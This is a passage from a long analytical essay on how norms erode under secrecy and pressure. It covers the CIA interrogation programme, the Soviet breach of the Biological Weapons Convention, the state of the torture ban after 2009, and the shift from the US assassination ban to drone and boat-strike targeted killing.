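The CIA assured the Justice Department that interrogators would not repeat the techniques excessively, would begin with the mildest, and would always give a prisoner the chance to talk first. It also said that medical staff could stop a session at any time. Feinstein told the Senate that the agency did not keep any of these promises consistently. Interrogators often began with harsh methods as soon as a prisoner arrived. The CIA ordered that questioning Abu Zubaydah should take precedence over his medical care, and a bullet wound from his capture got worse. The agency had also misinformed the Justice Department's lawyers about his standing in al Qaeda and how sure his interrogators were that he was withholding information about planned attacks.

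The Office of Legal Counsel did not verify what the CIA told it. Its lawyers warned that their conclusions might not apply if the facts changed, but the agency rarely corrected wrong information it had given them, even after discovering the errors. Interrogators also went beyond the opinions. Before mid-2004 they doused prisoners with cold water and controlled their food, although the Justice Department had approved neither practice. They also used the listed techniques on at least 17 people without permission from CIA headquarters.

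Secrecy protected the legal reasoning behind the CIA programme as well as the facts about it. The Justice Department withdrew the Bybee memo in the month it leaked, while the classified companion memo on interrogation techniques stayed in force almost a year longer. The comparison is imperfect because Jack Goldsmith already had doubts about the opinions, but he had not withdrawn the Bybee memo before it leaked.

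### Did the techniques work?

The CIA told the White House that people would die if the programme ended, citing terrorist plots it said its interrogators had foiled and terrorists it said they had helped to catch. The committee examined 20 of the most prominent examples and concluded that none met the CIA's own standard, which required the techniques to yield intelligence that was "otherwise unavailable". In some cases the prisoners' information had nothing to do with the success. In others the government already had the information from another source, or the prisoner had given it before interrogators used the techniques. Some of the plots had never been practical.

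The committee found that seven of the 39 CIA prisoners produced no intelligence, that several invented threats, and that others gave accurate information without harsh treatment. In 1989, the CIA itself had told Congress that inhumane techniques "will probably result in false answers".

CIA director John Brennan sent the agency's response to the committee in June 2013, and the agency released it to a records requester in 2025. In it, Brennan agreed that the CIA had been unprepared, had detained some people on a flawed reading of its authority, and had never carried out a comprehensive, independent study of whether the techniques worked. He also agreed that the contractors who helped design the techniques should not have been assessing them. But he denied that the CIA had deliberately misled anyone, and maintained that the detention programme as a whole had produced unique intelligence that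 saved lives. He wrote that it was "unknowable" whether interrogators could have obtained that intelligence without the harsh techniques.

The committee's Republicans rejected much more. Chambliss, Burr and colleagues (2014), in *Minority Views*, complained that the majority had interviewed nobody, even after the criminal investigation closed, and had at first requested the emails of only 64 people. Their best counterexample is the capture of the al Qaeda member Ramzi bin al-Shibh by Pakistani forces in Karachi in September 2002. They argue that Abu Zubaydah, after aggressive questioning, identified him in photographs and gave interrogators enough information to conclude that he was in Karachi with Khalid Sheikh Mohammed. Fox News quoted the minority as having "no doubt" that the programme saved lives.

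The Republicans have a point about the interviews. Their example shows that prisoners sometimes gave useful information after harsh treatment, but not that the treatment was the reason, since Abu Zubaydah had also talked to the FBI agents who questioned him without force. Brennan's position damages the case for the programme, because the Justice Department's 2005 and 2007 findings that the techniques were lawful relied partly on the CIA's claim that they produced intelligence it could not get otherwise. If nobody can know whether that claim is true, the CIA should not have presented it to the lawyers as fact.

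Outsiders could have raised this objection at the time, but they did not have the files. Two of the people assessing the programme were contract psychologists who had devised its techniques, and their company eventually received $81 million. CIA officials also gave selected journalists classified accounts of the programme's successes, many of them inaccurate, and in 2005 a senior officer told a colleague that "we either get out and sell, or we get hammered". The agency could keep the evidence against these accounts secret.

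### The Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, forbids its parties to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. It lets them work with dangerous germs for protective and other peaceful purposes, so a laboratory's equipment does not by itself reveal a breach. The treaty did not provide for inspectors. A government that suspected another of cheating could ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

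Soviet leaders expanded their programme just as the treaty was coming into force. In 1973 and 1974 they created Biopreparat, an officially civilian organization that made some vaccines and medicines. Its institutes also developed weapons from anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases, alongside the military's own laboratories. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, later estimated that it employed about 30,000 people at its peak. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas describe layers of cover stories. Staff with little clearance believed they were doing ordinary biology, and others with more clearance believed they were preparing defences against foreign germ weapons.

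In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The KGB confiscated hospital records, but two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, hid tissue samples and notes. American officials asked for an explanation in 1980 and did not believe the answer, but could not disprove it. When Soviet doctors presented the meat story in the United States in 1988, some leading American scientists found it plausible. One of them, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, later led a team to the city. In 1994 he and his colleagues showed that on a single day most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and that livestock had died further along the same line.

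People who left the Soviet programme exposed it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the scale of the work. London and Washington protested privately to Mikhail Gorbachev, and in January 1991 Western experts visited four Biopreparat sites, where their hosts evaded many questions. Alibek left for the United States in 1992. That year President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the Soviet Union had violated the treaty, ordered the programme to end, and said that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Russia agreed to further visits but never opened its main military laboratories to them. An attempt to add an inspection system to the Convention failed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft.

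### Shame and the missing response

Soviet officials made no legal case for germ weapons, so they had no weak legal argument to protect through secrecy. They denied having a weapons programme and used the treaty's allowance for protective research as a cover story. They also had no independent bodies to work around, whereas the CIA had the FBI and a Senate committee. Thousands of Soviet scientists might have objected, but the cover stories kept many of them from knowing that their work was for weapons. Pasechnik knew, but he could protest effectively only by leaving the country.

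The Soviet case shows most clearly how secrecy prevents other governments from responding. American officials suspected a breach for more than a decade, but without inspectors or a credible witness they were left with an accusation Moscow could deny. By contrast, the political leaders of the countries that hosted CIA prisons generally knew about them, and tolerated them until the public found out. Press reports and pressure from host governments forced the CIA to move prisoners out of nearly every country where it had set up a site, and by March 2006 it was operating in only one. It last used the interrogation techniques in November 2007 and held nobody after April 2008.

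The CIA programme's records show a fear of exposure from early on. An interrogator warned one prisoner not to expect a trial because "we can never let the world know what I have done to you". Blakeley and Price (2024), in *Regime of torture*, argue that the United States still detains former CIA prisoners at Guantánamo Bay to keep the worst evidence from coming out. Such an intention is hard to prove across several administrations, but the CIA recorded it at the start in the case of Abu Zubaydah, when officers concluded in 2002 that he should remain incommunicado for the rest of his life.

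### When exposure harms a norm

Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018) that exposing violations of a norm can weaken the norm rather than protect it. A government that learns how many others are cheating may conclude that the rule matters less than it had thought and that breaking it will do little harm to its own reputation. They call this the pessimism mechanism. Under their threat mechanism, a government learns that a rival has gained a dangerous advantage and breaks the rule to defend itself.

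They model this formally with three states. One state breaks a rule, a second might follow its example, and a third, the enforcer, has secret evidence of the breach and decides whether to publish it. The enforcer should publish if that would make the violator stop, or if the second state would obey the rule regardless. It should hide the breach if publishing would not stop the violator and the second state would obey the rule while unsure about the breach but break it if it knew.

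Carnegie and Carson tested the model on 13 cases of countries seeking nuclear weapons and found that the United States had acted as the model predicts. American officials exposed South Korea's programme through leaks to the press, expecting Seoul to yield to pressure, and it did. They concealed five other programmes, including Israel's. Henry Kissinger wrote in 1969 that public knowledge of an Israeli bomb was "almost as dangerous as possession itself", because Arab states might seek their own bombs or ask for Soviet protection.

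Carnegie and Carson's argument gives little support to hiding the CIA programme. They note that human rights violations often pose little threat to other states, so the threat mechanism hardly applies. The pessimism mechanism might apply if other governments took American torture as a sign that the ban no longer counted. But exposure helped to end the programme, and in their model publicity is the better choice when it makes a violator stop. The model also assumes an enforcer that wants to preserve the rule, whereas the CIA was hiding its own breach.

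Carnegie and Carson's argument should fit germ weapons much better, because one country's arsenal can endanger others. Yet the Reagan administration publicly accused Moscow of violating the Convention in 1984, and the United States did not restart its own germ weapons programme. No country left the treaty after Yeltsin's admission. This evidence against their argument is weaker than it seems, because the United States had nuclear weapons to deter a germ attack and Yeltsin was promising to close the programme he confessed to. Britain and the United States kept Pasechnik's evidence private, somewhat like the enforcer in the model, but mainly to avoid weakening Gorbachev while they negotiated the end of the Cold War.

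The Soviet programme also shows that pessimism about compliance can spread without any violation being exposed. In his memoir *Biohazard* (1999), Alibek recalls that when he was a new recruit, a KGB officer told him that the treaty banned their work but that the Americans were surely cheating too. He believed this until December 1991, when he toured former American weapons sites and found no sign of a programme. The damage came from a false suspicion that inspections could have corrected years earlier. Carnegie and Carson recognize this danger, writing that if an enforcer is known to hide violations, other states may suspect breaches that never happened and arm in response.

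A government that hides a breach also concedes that the norm still has public authority. Neither Washington nor Moscow claimed a right to do what it was hiding, and Russia later did the same when it concealed tests of a missile that the INF Treaty banned. This concession did not help the prisoners at COBALT, but it left both rules in force for others to use. Yeltsin could end the germ programme by ordering Russia to obey a treaty it had never renounced. When Feinstein presented her committee's findings to the Senate, she could quote the torture convention's ban on exceptions as a rule that the United States still accepted.

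## What happened to the torture ban afterwards

In their 2019 study, Schmidt and Sikkink used treaty records, leaked diplomatic cables and human rights statistics to test whether American torture had led other governments to claim the same exception or to torture more themselves. They found no worldwide collapse of the ban, but torture increased in the countries that had actively helped the CIA, compared with the rest.

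### Reactions from other governments

After 2000, more than forty countries joined the Convention against Torture, bringing the total to 162 parties by 2017. Ten of the new parties refused to recognize the authority of the UN committee that monitors the treaty, and four put their own law above the treaty's definition of torture, much as the United States had in 1994. Other governments challenged such reservations more often than before. Twenty-six filed formal objections, which may have led Qatar to withdraw its reservations. Governments also opened themselves to more scrutiny, and the number with a standing invitation to UN human rights investigators rose from 32 in 2001 to 117 by 2017.

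The diplomatic cables that WikiLeaks published in 2010 and 2011 show what officials said in private. About two-thirds of the 251,287 cables date from 2004 to 2008, when the dispute over American conduct was at its height. Dutch officials brought up Guantánamo at every human rights meeting with the Americans for at least a year from August 2002. By 2004 many European officials were so frustrated that they avoided the subject in formal meetings. Pressure grew after the Abu Ghraib photographs and the leaked memos, but the European Union made no public statement until December 2006, three months after Bush acknowledged the secret prisons, and it buried that statement in a longer document.

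Some governments acted on their objections. Dutch ministers worried that prisoners taken by their special forces would end up at Guantánamo, and this held up a deployment to Afghanistan for nearly two and a half years. Finland's parliament delayed an extradition treaty until 2007. Britain began requiring the American embassy to submit a request for every intelligence flight through the country. In 2004 an Irish official warned that if a plane on a prisoner-transport route stopped at Shannon airport, government lawyers might have to conclude that Ireland was violating the torture conventions.

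Schmidt and Sikkink conclude from such cases that governments resisted most where officials expected courts or voters to hold them responsible. In these countries, fear of the courts did much to restrain officials in place of belief in the norm. Later rulings showed that the fear was justified. In 2009 an Italian court convicted 23 Americans in their absence, along with two Italians, for kidnapping a terrorism suspect in Milan and sending him to Egypt, where he was tortured. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against Macedonia, Poland, Italy, Romania and Lithuania for their part in the CIA programme.

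Other governments used American conduct to justify their own or to deflect criticism. A European official said in 2004 that Sudan had borrowed the concept of "illegal combatants" to justify some of its actions. After a coup attempt in the Comoros, officials there called their treatment of detainees "enhanced interrogation techniques". At the UN in 2007, China, Iran, North Korea, Syria and Cuba argued that the United States had no standing to criticize others on human rights. But a charge of hypocrisy only works if the rule still counts, and Schmidt and Sikkink found no government that applauded torture or declared the ban dead. This fits Charli Carpenter's suggestion that the violation might damage the violator more than the norm.

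The cables are an incomplete record because none is top secret and some countries appear far more often than others. Governments that privately approved of the programme would also have had more reason to discuss it with the CIA than with an American ambassador.

### Torture by the CIA's partners

To measure practice, Schmidt and Sikkink used the CIRI Human Rights Data Project, whose researchers grade governments using annual reports from Amnesty International and the US State Department. Each country gets one of three grades for torture each year, which Schmidt and Sikkink ordered from 0 for no reported torture to 2 for systematic torture. Across 202 countries from 1981 to 2011, the average grade rose mainly before 1990, while the United States was supporting the ban. From 2000 it stayed roughly level and may have fallen slightly. However, a three-grade scale is crude, and it cannot show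 torture getting worse in a country that already has the worst grade.

A separate analysis of the CIA's partners gave a different result. In 2013 the Open Society Justice Initiative, a legal advocacy group, identified 53 countries that had assisted the programme. Thirteen had only let CIA flights cross their territory, land or refuel. The other forty had helped to seize suspects, hosted a secret prison, or tortured prisoners on the CIA's behalf. Before 2001 the average torture scores of these forty did not differ significantly from those of other countries, but afterwards they worsened by comparison.

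Schmidt and Sikkink think the more likely explanation is that working with the CIA made partner governments think abuse was now acceptable. The Gambia had helped the agency transfer two men in 2002. In 2006 its government held at least 27 people in secret after an alleged coup attempt and tortured some of them. When an American official complained, the speaker of the national assembly replied that "the world is different since 9/11" and pointed to Guantánamo. Publicity about the programme might also have led monitors to watch the partners more closely and so record more abuse. Schmidt and Sikkink find this less likely because the big European inquiry of 2007 concentrated on European governments, while the jump in scores around that time came almost entirely from countries elsewhere, such as Algeria, Jordan, Malaysia and Yemen.

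Schmidt and Sikkink's companion study, *Partners in Crime* (2018), tested the pattern more formally in 168 countries from 1992 to 2011. It used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how the partners changed with how other countries changed over the same years. This removes permanent differences between countries and trends that affect all of them. The study also adjusted for wealth, civil conflict, terrorist attacks, trade with the United States and American military aid. Its main measure rates countries from 0 to 8 on torture, political killings, disappearances and political imprisonment, with higher scores meaning more respect for rights. Among the 28 authoritarian partners, cooperation was associated with a score about 0.29 points lower. Among the 12 democratic partners, the estimated drop was 0.13 points, small enough to be due to chance.

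That contrast is uncertain because both estimates are imprecise and the gap between them on this measure could be due to chance. The evidence is stronger for disappearances, which became more common among authoritarian partners but not among democratic ones. The published regressions do not isolate torture, which they include only as part of a combined score.

Schmidt and Sikkink acknowledge that their study cannot establish cause. The CIA did not pick its partners at random. Political Violence at a Glance's *Security-Civil Liberties Trade-offs* (2018) notes that Britain, Poland and Romania had already abstained with the United States on a 1999 resolution about human rights and terrorism. This is a smaller problem because all three were democracies, and practice did not clearly worsen among democracies. Shared enemies are a more serious problem. The CIA captured members of a Libyan Islamist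 group that wanted to overthrow Muammar Gaddafi, so his government had its own reasons both to cooperate and to repress. Counts of terrorist attacks measure only part of such a threat.

### American opinion

Gronke, Rejali and colleagues collected 32 polls for *U.S. Public Opinion on Torture, 2001–2009* (2010) and found no majority in favor of torture until June 2009, five months after Obama had banned the CIA's methods. On average, 55 percent of respondents opposed torture and 41 percent supported it, though the results varied widely with the question asked. Many journalists and politicians had believed that most Americans supported torture during the Bush years.

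| Date | Question, in brief | For (%) | Against (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2001 | Should the government torture known terrorists who know details of future attacks in the US? | 45 | 53 |
| September 2003 | Should it physically torture terrorism suspects to get information? | 23 | 73 |
| July 2004 | Can torturing suspected terrorists to gain important information be justified often or sometimes (for), or rarely or never (against)? | 43 | 53 |
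| August 2006 | Should it allow torture of terrorism suspects as a way to prevent attacks? | 15 | 81 |
| February 2009 | Same question as July 2004 | 44 | 51 |
| April 2009 | Same question as July 2004 | 49 | 47 |
| November 2009 | Same question as July 2004 | 54 | 41 |

Gronke and colleagues count people who answered "rarely" as opponents of torture. This is reasonable for measuring how eager the public was for torture, but the Convention allows no exceptions, and people who think torture is rarely justified accept some. Pew Research Center's *Public Remains Divided Over Use of Torture* (2009) reported that in an April 2009 poll, 22 percent said "rarely" and only 25 percent said "never". So even when supporters of torture were in the minority, most Americans did not reject it in all cases. Troops were more opposed than civilians. In a 2006 survey of American forces in Iraq, 59 percent of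 Army soldiers and 56 percent of Marines rejected torture even to save a comrade's life.

People also responded differently to specific methods than to the word "torture". In 2004 about four in five Americans opposed holding a prisoner's head under water, while about two-thirds accepted depriving him of sleep. In 2009, 55 percent favoured "harsh interrogation" in a Gallup poll that named no methods.

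Support for torture rose by ten points between February and November 2009. The question stayed the same, so wording cannot explain the increase. Gronke and colleagues suspect that torture, like the death penalty, had become a partisan symbol that Republicans could support to show they were tough on security. The parties were already far apart in early 2009, when 43 percent of Democrats but only 15 percent of Republicans said torture was never justified, according to Heimlich (2009), in *The Dark Side*. Obama then made the ban his own policy, and former vice president Dick Cheney returned to public life to defend the old methods. Between 2004 and 2009 the share of Republicans who thought a complete ban too restrictive grew from 30 to 39 percent. Yet Republicans became less willing to accept specific techniques over the same period, which suggests that many were expressing party loyalty more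 than a view about what interrogators should do. The economic slump is another possible cause, since people in poorer countries tend to be less opposed to torture.

Supporters of torture also overestimated their numbers. In a survey just before the 2008 election, 15 percent of respondents thought torture was often justified, and they believed more than a third of the country agreed with them. Gronke and colleagues suggest that politicians such as Cheney made the same mistake, though the researchers had no survey data on politicians.

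After the Senate published its findings in December 2014, a Washington Post–ABC News poll found that a majority thought the CIA's use of torture had been justified (Johnson, Mora and Schmidt 2016). The question asked about what the government had already done after a terrorist attack, which is easier to excuse than a proposal to resume torture. In January 2017 Pew offered a simpler choice, and 48 percent said torture was acceptable in some circumstances while 49 percent said it never was. The share saying "never" was almost twice that of April 2009, but the new question had no "rarely" option, so the increase does not prove that opinion had changed.

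### Did the norm recover?

In *How Norms Die*, Kutz allows that Obama may have revived the ban in 2009, because a norm can lie dormant and return. On this reading, the CIA programme was an aberration that the courts, Congress and a new president corrected. But Donald Trump promised during the 2016 campaign to bring back waterboarding and "a hell of a lot worse". During his first weeks in office, the press obtained a draft order for a review of whether to restart secret interrogations abroad, possibly in CIA prisons. His administration did not go through with it. Schmidt and Sikkink think this was largely because the military and the foreign policy establishment objected.

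The ban survived this test, but it no longer kept officials from considering torture. Trump had won an election while openly promising torture, which Bush's officials had always denied using. James Mattis, his defence secretary, had changed Trump's mind, at least for a while, by telling him that a pack of cigarettes and a couple of beers worked better. Mattis may simply have chosen the argument most likely to persuade Trump, but an argument about results gives no reason to reject torture to anyone who believes that it works. In 2018 Trump appointed Gina Haspel, who had overseen torture at a secret prison, to run the CIA.

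Other scholars doubt that the norm ever governed practice as its admirers thought. The political scientist Darius Rejali argued in *Torture and Democracy* (2007) that when outsiders began to monitor how democracies treated prisoners, officials turned to "stealth torture", which leaves no marks. If he is right, the ban did more to change democracies' methods of torture than to stop them from torturing. According to d'Ambruoso's summary in *The Persistence of Torture* (2016), Rejali also argued that the CIA's techniques owed more to American slavery and British military punishments than to fascist or communist interrogators, and that they survived in colonial wars and interrogation manuals.

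d'Ambruoso adds that the norm itself has two features that can lead to torture. One is its vague boundary. Nobody can specify the hour at which forced standing becomes torture, so officials can always describe their own methods as something milder. The other is its reputation. Some officials assume that in a brutal contest the side willing to break the rules has an advantage, so the ban itself makes torture look effective. They then look for methods harsh enough to work but mild enough to defend.

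He traces this pattern through three periods. American soldiers who used the "water cure" in the Philippines between 1899 and 1902 defended themselves by saying the enemy did worse. A 1963 CIA manual contrasted its psychological methods with cruder physical ones. The approval of the CIA's ten techniques in 2002 fits the pattern closely. Vietnam fits less well, because many soldiers who tortured there acted out of anger or racism and later admitted that it was torture.

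This history suggests that some American officials considered torture before 2001 despite the ban. But the norm still affected how officials responded to exposure. When members of Congress heard in the 1970s that an American police aid programme was complicit in torture in Brazil and Uruguay, the government closed the programme. In the 1990s the Pentagon withdrew training manuals that condoned torture, though it disciplined nobody. After 2001, officials responded to exposure by replacing their legal memos but kept the techniques.

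Blakeley and Price take a third view, that the abuse never fully ended. They argue that continued detention at Guantánamo, denial of health care, and death penalty trials before military commissions together form a "regime of torture" that prolongs the effects of what the CIA did. The Convention obliges governments to prosecute torturers and to give victims redress, including rehabilitation, and the United States has plainly failed to do this for the CIA's prisoners. It is less clear whether that failure is itself torture, because officials would have to be causing the suffering intentionally.

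Better records could help decide between these accounts. If the ban recovered after 2009, internal files on important captures since then should show officials never considering torture, rather than considering it and rejecting it as ineffective. Rejali and d'Ambruoso would gain support if older files showed regular use of methods that leave no marks, or if newer ones showed interrogators testing the limits of the Army Field Manual. For Guantánamo, the best evidence would be independent medical examinations and documents showing who limited the prisoners' treatment and why.

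Public evidence suggests that the torture ban has recovered in law but only weakly elsewhere. Military judges at Guantánamo have begun to exclude confessions because the defendants had been tortured. One judge threw out Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri's confession in 2023, and in April 2025 another threw out the confession of Ammar al-Baluchi, a defendant in the September 11 case. But in July 2025 a federal appeals court cancelled plea agreements that would have given three other defendants in that case life sentences, so they still had no verdict more than two decades after their capture.

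The limits Congress put on interrogation in 2015 were still law at the end of 2025, but they protect only people whom the United States holds or effectively controls. In March 2025 the government sent more than 200 Venezuelans to a prison in El Salvador and paid for their detention there. After their release that July, many said guards had beaten them repeatedly. The government did not send them there for interrogation, but the Convention against Torture also forbids governments from handing people over to a country where they are likely to face torture.

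## The American ban on assassination and the turn to targeted killing

Congress made torture a crime, but it never put the ban on assassination into a statute. The ban rests on an executive order, which any president can rewrite. No president has repealed it, but over four decades officials narrowed it until it allowed targeted killing, in which a government deliberately kills a person it has chosen in advance.

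### An order without a definition

In 1975 a Senate committee under Frank Church investigated CIA plots against foreign leaders, including several attempts to kill Fidel Castro. The committee wanted to ban assassination by statute, so that presidents could not decide the matter alone. *Death by Reinterpretation* (Trenta, 2021) describes the proposed terms. The ban would cover killings, attempts and conspiracies, including those carried out through proxies, and it would protect leaders of governments, insurgent forces and political parties. It would not apply in a declared war, or when a president used force in accordance with the War Powers Resolution, the 1973 law that limits military action without Congress's approval. The committee also allowed for two extreme cases, a new Hitler and a grave national emergency.

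President Gerald Ford headed off the statute by issuing his own order in February 1976. He forbade government employees to "engage in, or conspire to engage in, political assassination" but did not define the term. His White House left the wording vague to avoid constraining later presidents. Jimmy Carter dropped the word "political" in 1978, and Ronald Reagan kept the ban in his 1981 order, which is still in force.

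### The 1986 strike on Libya

In April 1986 a bomb exploded in a Berlin discotheque, and the United States blamed Libya. American aircraft then attacked Libyan targets, including Muammar Gaddafi's compound. The White House had a statement ready in case he died, calling his death "a fortuitous by-product of our act of self-defence". In *How Norms Die*, Kutz takes this preparation as evidence that officials had internalized the ban on assassination. They worried about how the attack would look even though attacking an enemy commander in self-defence was plausibly lawful.

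Trenta's archival research suggests that officials took care to hide an attempt to kill Gaddafi. A month before the Berlin bombing, Secretary of State George Shultz told colleagues that American forces should "plaster him and his military targets". The Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed bombing Gaddafi's compound because civilians might die, but Reagan overruled them. White House staff delayed the raid to get more recent information on Gaddafi's whereabouts.

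By then the administration's lawyers had been narrowing the ban for some time. After the 1983 bombing of the Marine barracks in Beirut, CIA director William Casey backed a plan to train Lebanese teams to attack terrorists. His deputy, John McMahon, objected that if the president wanted terrorists killed, he should repeal the order, because otherwise the CIA would take the blame. Casey told the agency's top lawyer, Stanley Sporkin, to "find me a legal way to do it". Sporkin concluded that the ban did not cover counterterrorism and protected only heads of state. In March 1985, according to Trenta, one of the CIA-trained teams set off a car bomb in Beirut that missed its target, a Shia cleric, and killed eighty civilians.

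Sporkin's reading could not justify an attack on Gaddafi, who was a head of state. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, argued that a leader has no immunity when he is at a proper military target, and that the raid was self-defence against a continuing pattern of attacks. In 1989 an Army lawyer, Hays Parks, turned this into a general rule that killing in self-defence was not assassination, whether the enemy was a state, a guerrilla force or a terrorist group.

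Some of Trenta's evidence, including Casey's remarks, comes from biographies and journalism, but the pattern is clear enough to show that the decay began well before 2001. Officials were already treating the ban as an obstacle, which is the third of Kutz's signs. The ban still affected what they would openly order. In 1998 the Clinton administration let commandos and undercover agents use lethal force against the leaders of hostile organizations, provided nobody gave a specific order to kill a specific person.

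### From condemning targeted killing to adopting it

In the summer of 2001, Israel was openly carrying out targeted killings of Palestinian militants. The American ambassador, Martin Indyk, told Israeli television in July, "They are extrajudicial killings, and we do not support that." In a poll that August, 68 percent of Americans disapproved of the Israeli policy. Kutz cautions that this figure may reflect views about Israel's treatment of the Palestinians. He found no polls from before that September that asked Americans about assassination in general.

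Sixteen months after Indyk's statement, a CIA drone killed Qaed Salim Sinan al-Harethi, an al Qaeda suspect, in Yemen, far from the battlefield in Afghanistan. A State Department spokesman insisted that the United States still rejected Israel's policy and that this case was different. The department's human rights reports continued to list targeted killings among Israel's serious abuses until the 2004 edition, which mentioned them more cautiously.

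Drone strikes increased quickly in 2008, Bush's last full year in office, and became Barack Obama's preferred weapon against terrorists. By 2014 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism had counted about 390 American strikes in Pakistan, more than 1,000 in Afghanistan and at least 65 in Yemen. Some were "signature strikes", in which operators attacked people because they seemed to behave like militants, without knowing their identities.

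The Obama administration publicly defended the policy. One of its main advocates was Harold Koh, then the State Department's legal adviser, whose theory explains how governments internalize international law. In a 2010 speech he argued that killing enemy leaders with precise weapons, in self-defence or during an armed conflict, is lawful and therefore not assassination. He accepted the norm against assassination but read it as forbidding only killings that were already illegal.

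Self-defence normally requires an imminent attack. In a 2011 paper, which leaked in 2013, the Justice Department argued that a threat could be imminent without clear evidence of a specific attack in the immediate future. Its lawyers reasoned that al Qaeda's leaders were always planning attacks, that the government might not know of every plot, and that waiting for certainty could leave too little time to act. A leader who had recently taken part in such plots therefore counted as an imminent threat unless there was evidence that he had given them up. Under this definition, imminence depends on the person rather than on a particular attack, so someone can remain an imminent threat for years.

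In 2012 Obama's counterterrorism adviser, John Brennan, added an ethical defence, arguing that drone strikes met the law of war's tests of necessity, proportionality and humanity. By February 2014, 66 percent of Americans supported drone strikes abroad. Most had already approved of such killings when pollsters used a harsher word. In polls after the 2001 attacks, between 60 and 80 percent supported the CIA "assassinating" terrorists.

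### Soleimani and the drug boats

On 3 January 2020 an American drone killed Qassem Soleimani, the general who led Iran's Quds Force, near Baghdad airport. The United States was not at war with Iran, so killing one of its senior officials came much closer to what the Church Committee had wanted to forbid than killing an al Qaeda fighter did. President Trump said that Soleimani had been planning imminent attacks, but in its legal notice to Congress the next month the administration stressed past attacks by Iran and its allies and the need to deter more. The Pentagon announced within hours that it had killed Soleimani on the president's orders, whereas Reagan's officials had denied that they were trying to kill Gaddafi.

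In 2025 the Trump administration began using counterterrorism methods against drug smuggling. As the federal judge Paul Engelmayer recounts in *Opinion & Order* (2026), Trump in July authorized military force against criminal groups he had designated as terrorist organizations. In August Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered lethal strikes on suspected drug boats, reportedly without requiring the military to identify anyone on board. The strikes began in the Caribbean on 2 September and later spread to the eastern Pacific. By early December 2026 they had killed at least 248 people, according to CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Caribbean Sea, killing 2 people* (2026).

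If nobody has to know who is on a boat before it is hit, the boat strikes resemble signature strikes, aimed at suspected criminals, and are not assassinations in the usual sense. Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026) reported that after the seventy-third disclosed strike, on 30 November 2026, the military called the six dead "narco-terrorists" but gave no names or nationalities.

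The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued its opinion on the boat strikes on 5 September 2025, three days after they began. The opinion is secret, but the office's lawyers reportedly concluded that the United States is in an armed conflict with drug cartels and that personnel who take part are immune from prosecution, according to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale for Keeping Boat Strikes Memo*. The center and the American Civil Liberties Union sued for the opinion's release. On 30 September 2026 Judge Engelmayer found that the Pentagon had adopted the opinion as its working law, and he rejected the government's claims of attorney-client and deliberative privilege, as Klasfeld (2026) reported in *Judge orders Trump DOJ to produce boat strikes memo*. But he held that the privilege for advice to the president might cover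 the whole document unless officials had circulated it too widely, and he ordered the government to show him who had received it. The government asked him to withdraw that order, and on 27 October he refused, calling its arguments baseless.

The CIA hid both its interrogations and the legal opinions behind them. In the boat strikes, the administration announces the killings and hides only the legal argument for them, so critics know what it is doing but cannot assess its legal reasoning.

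### Was targeted killing in war ever forbidden?

Many military lawyers would deny that any norm decayed, because the law of war has long allowed armies to kill particular enemies. Hugo Grotius, a founder of international law, wrote in 1625 that it was lawful to kill an enemy anywhere, though he condemned killings by treachery. In 1943 American pilots ambushed and killed Admiral Yamamoto, who had planned the attack on Pearl Harbor.

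Kutz replies that American practice mostly followed an older and broader ban in the Lieber Code, which governed the Union army in the Civil War. He reads the code's article on assassination as forbidding all killing of selected individuals. That reading is hard to support, because the article condemns declaring an enemy an outlaw whom any captor may kill without trial, and offering rewards for killing him. An army does neither of these things when it targets an enemy commander.

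The Church Committee's proposal also counts against Kutz's argument. A week after the September 11 attacks, Congress authorized force against those responsible, invoking the War Powers Resolution. The ban the committee had proposed did not cover killing al Qaeda members under that authority.

But the argument from war cannot explain everything. Israel also said it was fighting an armed conflict in 2001, and Indyk still called its killings extrajudicial. The argument also doesn't easily cover the boat strikes. Congress has not authorized a war on drug cartels, and smuggling is a crime that the Coast Guard has long dealt with by boarding boats and arresting the crew. The limit on what counts as war, which used to restrict when the government could kill, has eroded most.

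### Comparison with torture

The Bush administration adopted torture within months, in what Kutz calls real panic among political leaders. He thinks officials developed the drone policy more coolly, because it promised results at less risk to Americans. Their lawyers also had an easier task. The law defined torture and allowed no exceptions, so lawyers had to argue that the CIA's methods fell short of it. Nobody had defined assassination, and the ban on it was an executive order, which is not generally a crime to break. To get around the ban, lawyers only had to describe a killing as an act of war or self-defence.

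Technology mattered much more for killing than for torture. Waterboarding was centuries old, but the United States first used armed drones in 2001. The 1986 raid on Libya took dozens of aircraft, and two American airmen died. A drone can watch a man for days and kill him without endangering a pilot, which removed a practical reason for restraint that was separate from the norm.

Professionals also reacted differently. FBI agents and senior military lawyers resisted torture, but Kutz found few direct signs of military resistance to drones.

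### Professionals, politicians and frightened voters

Kutz argues from the two cases that norms restraining violence survive best in professional groups that are fairly insulated from politics, such as military lawyers and interrogators, who see upholding these norms as a matter of honour. Civilian leaders answer to voters, who mostly do not share this code, and when voters are frightened, leaders push the professionals aside. He concludes that democracies are good at adopting such norms but bad at keeping them under stress.

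This claim does not easily explain why the military did not object to drones. Kutz answers that drones let civilian leaders order killings without mobilizing the wider military. This may be true of the CIA's strikes, but the Air Force flew many missions itself. A simpler explanation is that officers did not object because their profession had always allowed them to kill enemies in war. Insulated professionals defend the norms of their own profession, which may be quite permissive. Israel's Supreme Court, which is well insulated from voters and generally protective of civil liberties, set a fairly permissive standard for targeted killing in 2006.

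The Reagan years fit the claim better in one respect. McMahon and other career CIA officials who had lived through the investigations of the 1970s tried to uphold the ban, and Casey bypassed them. But he did it in secret, with no frightened public demanding assassinations.

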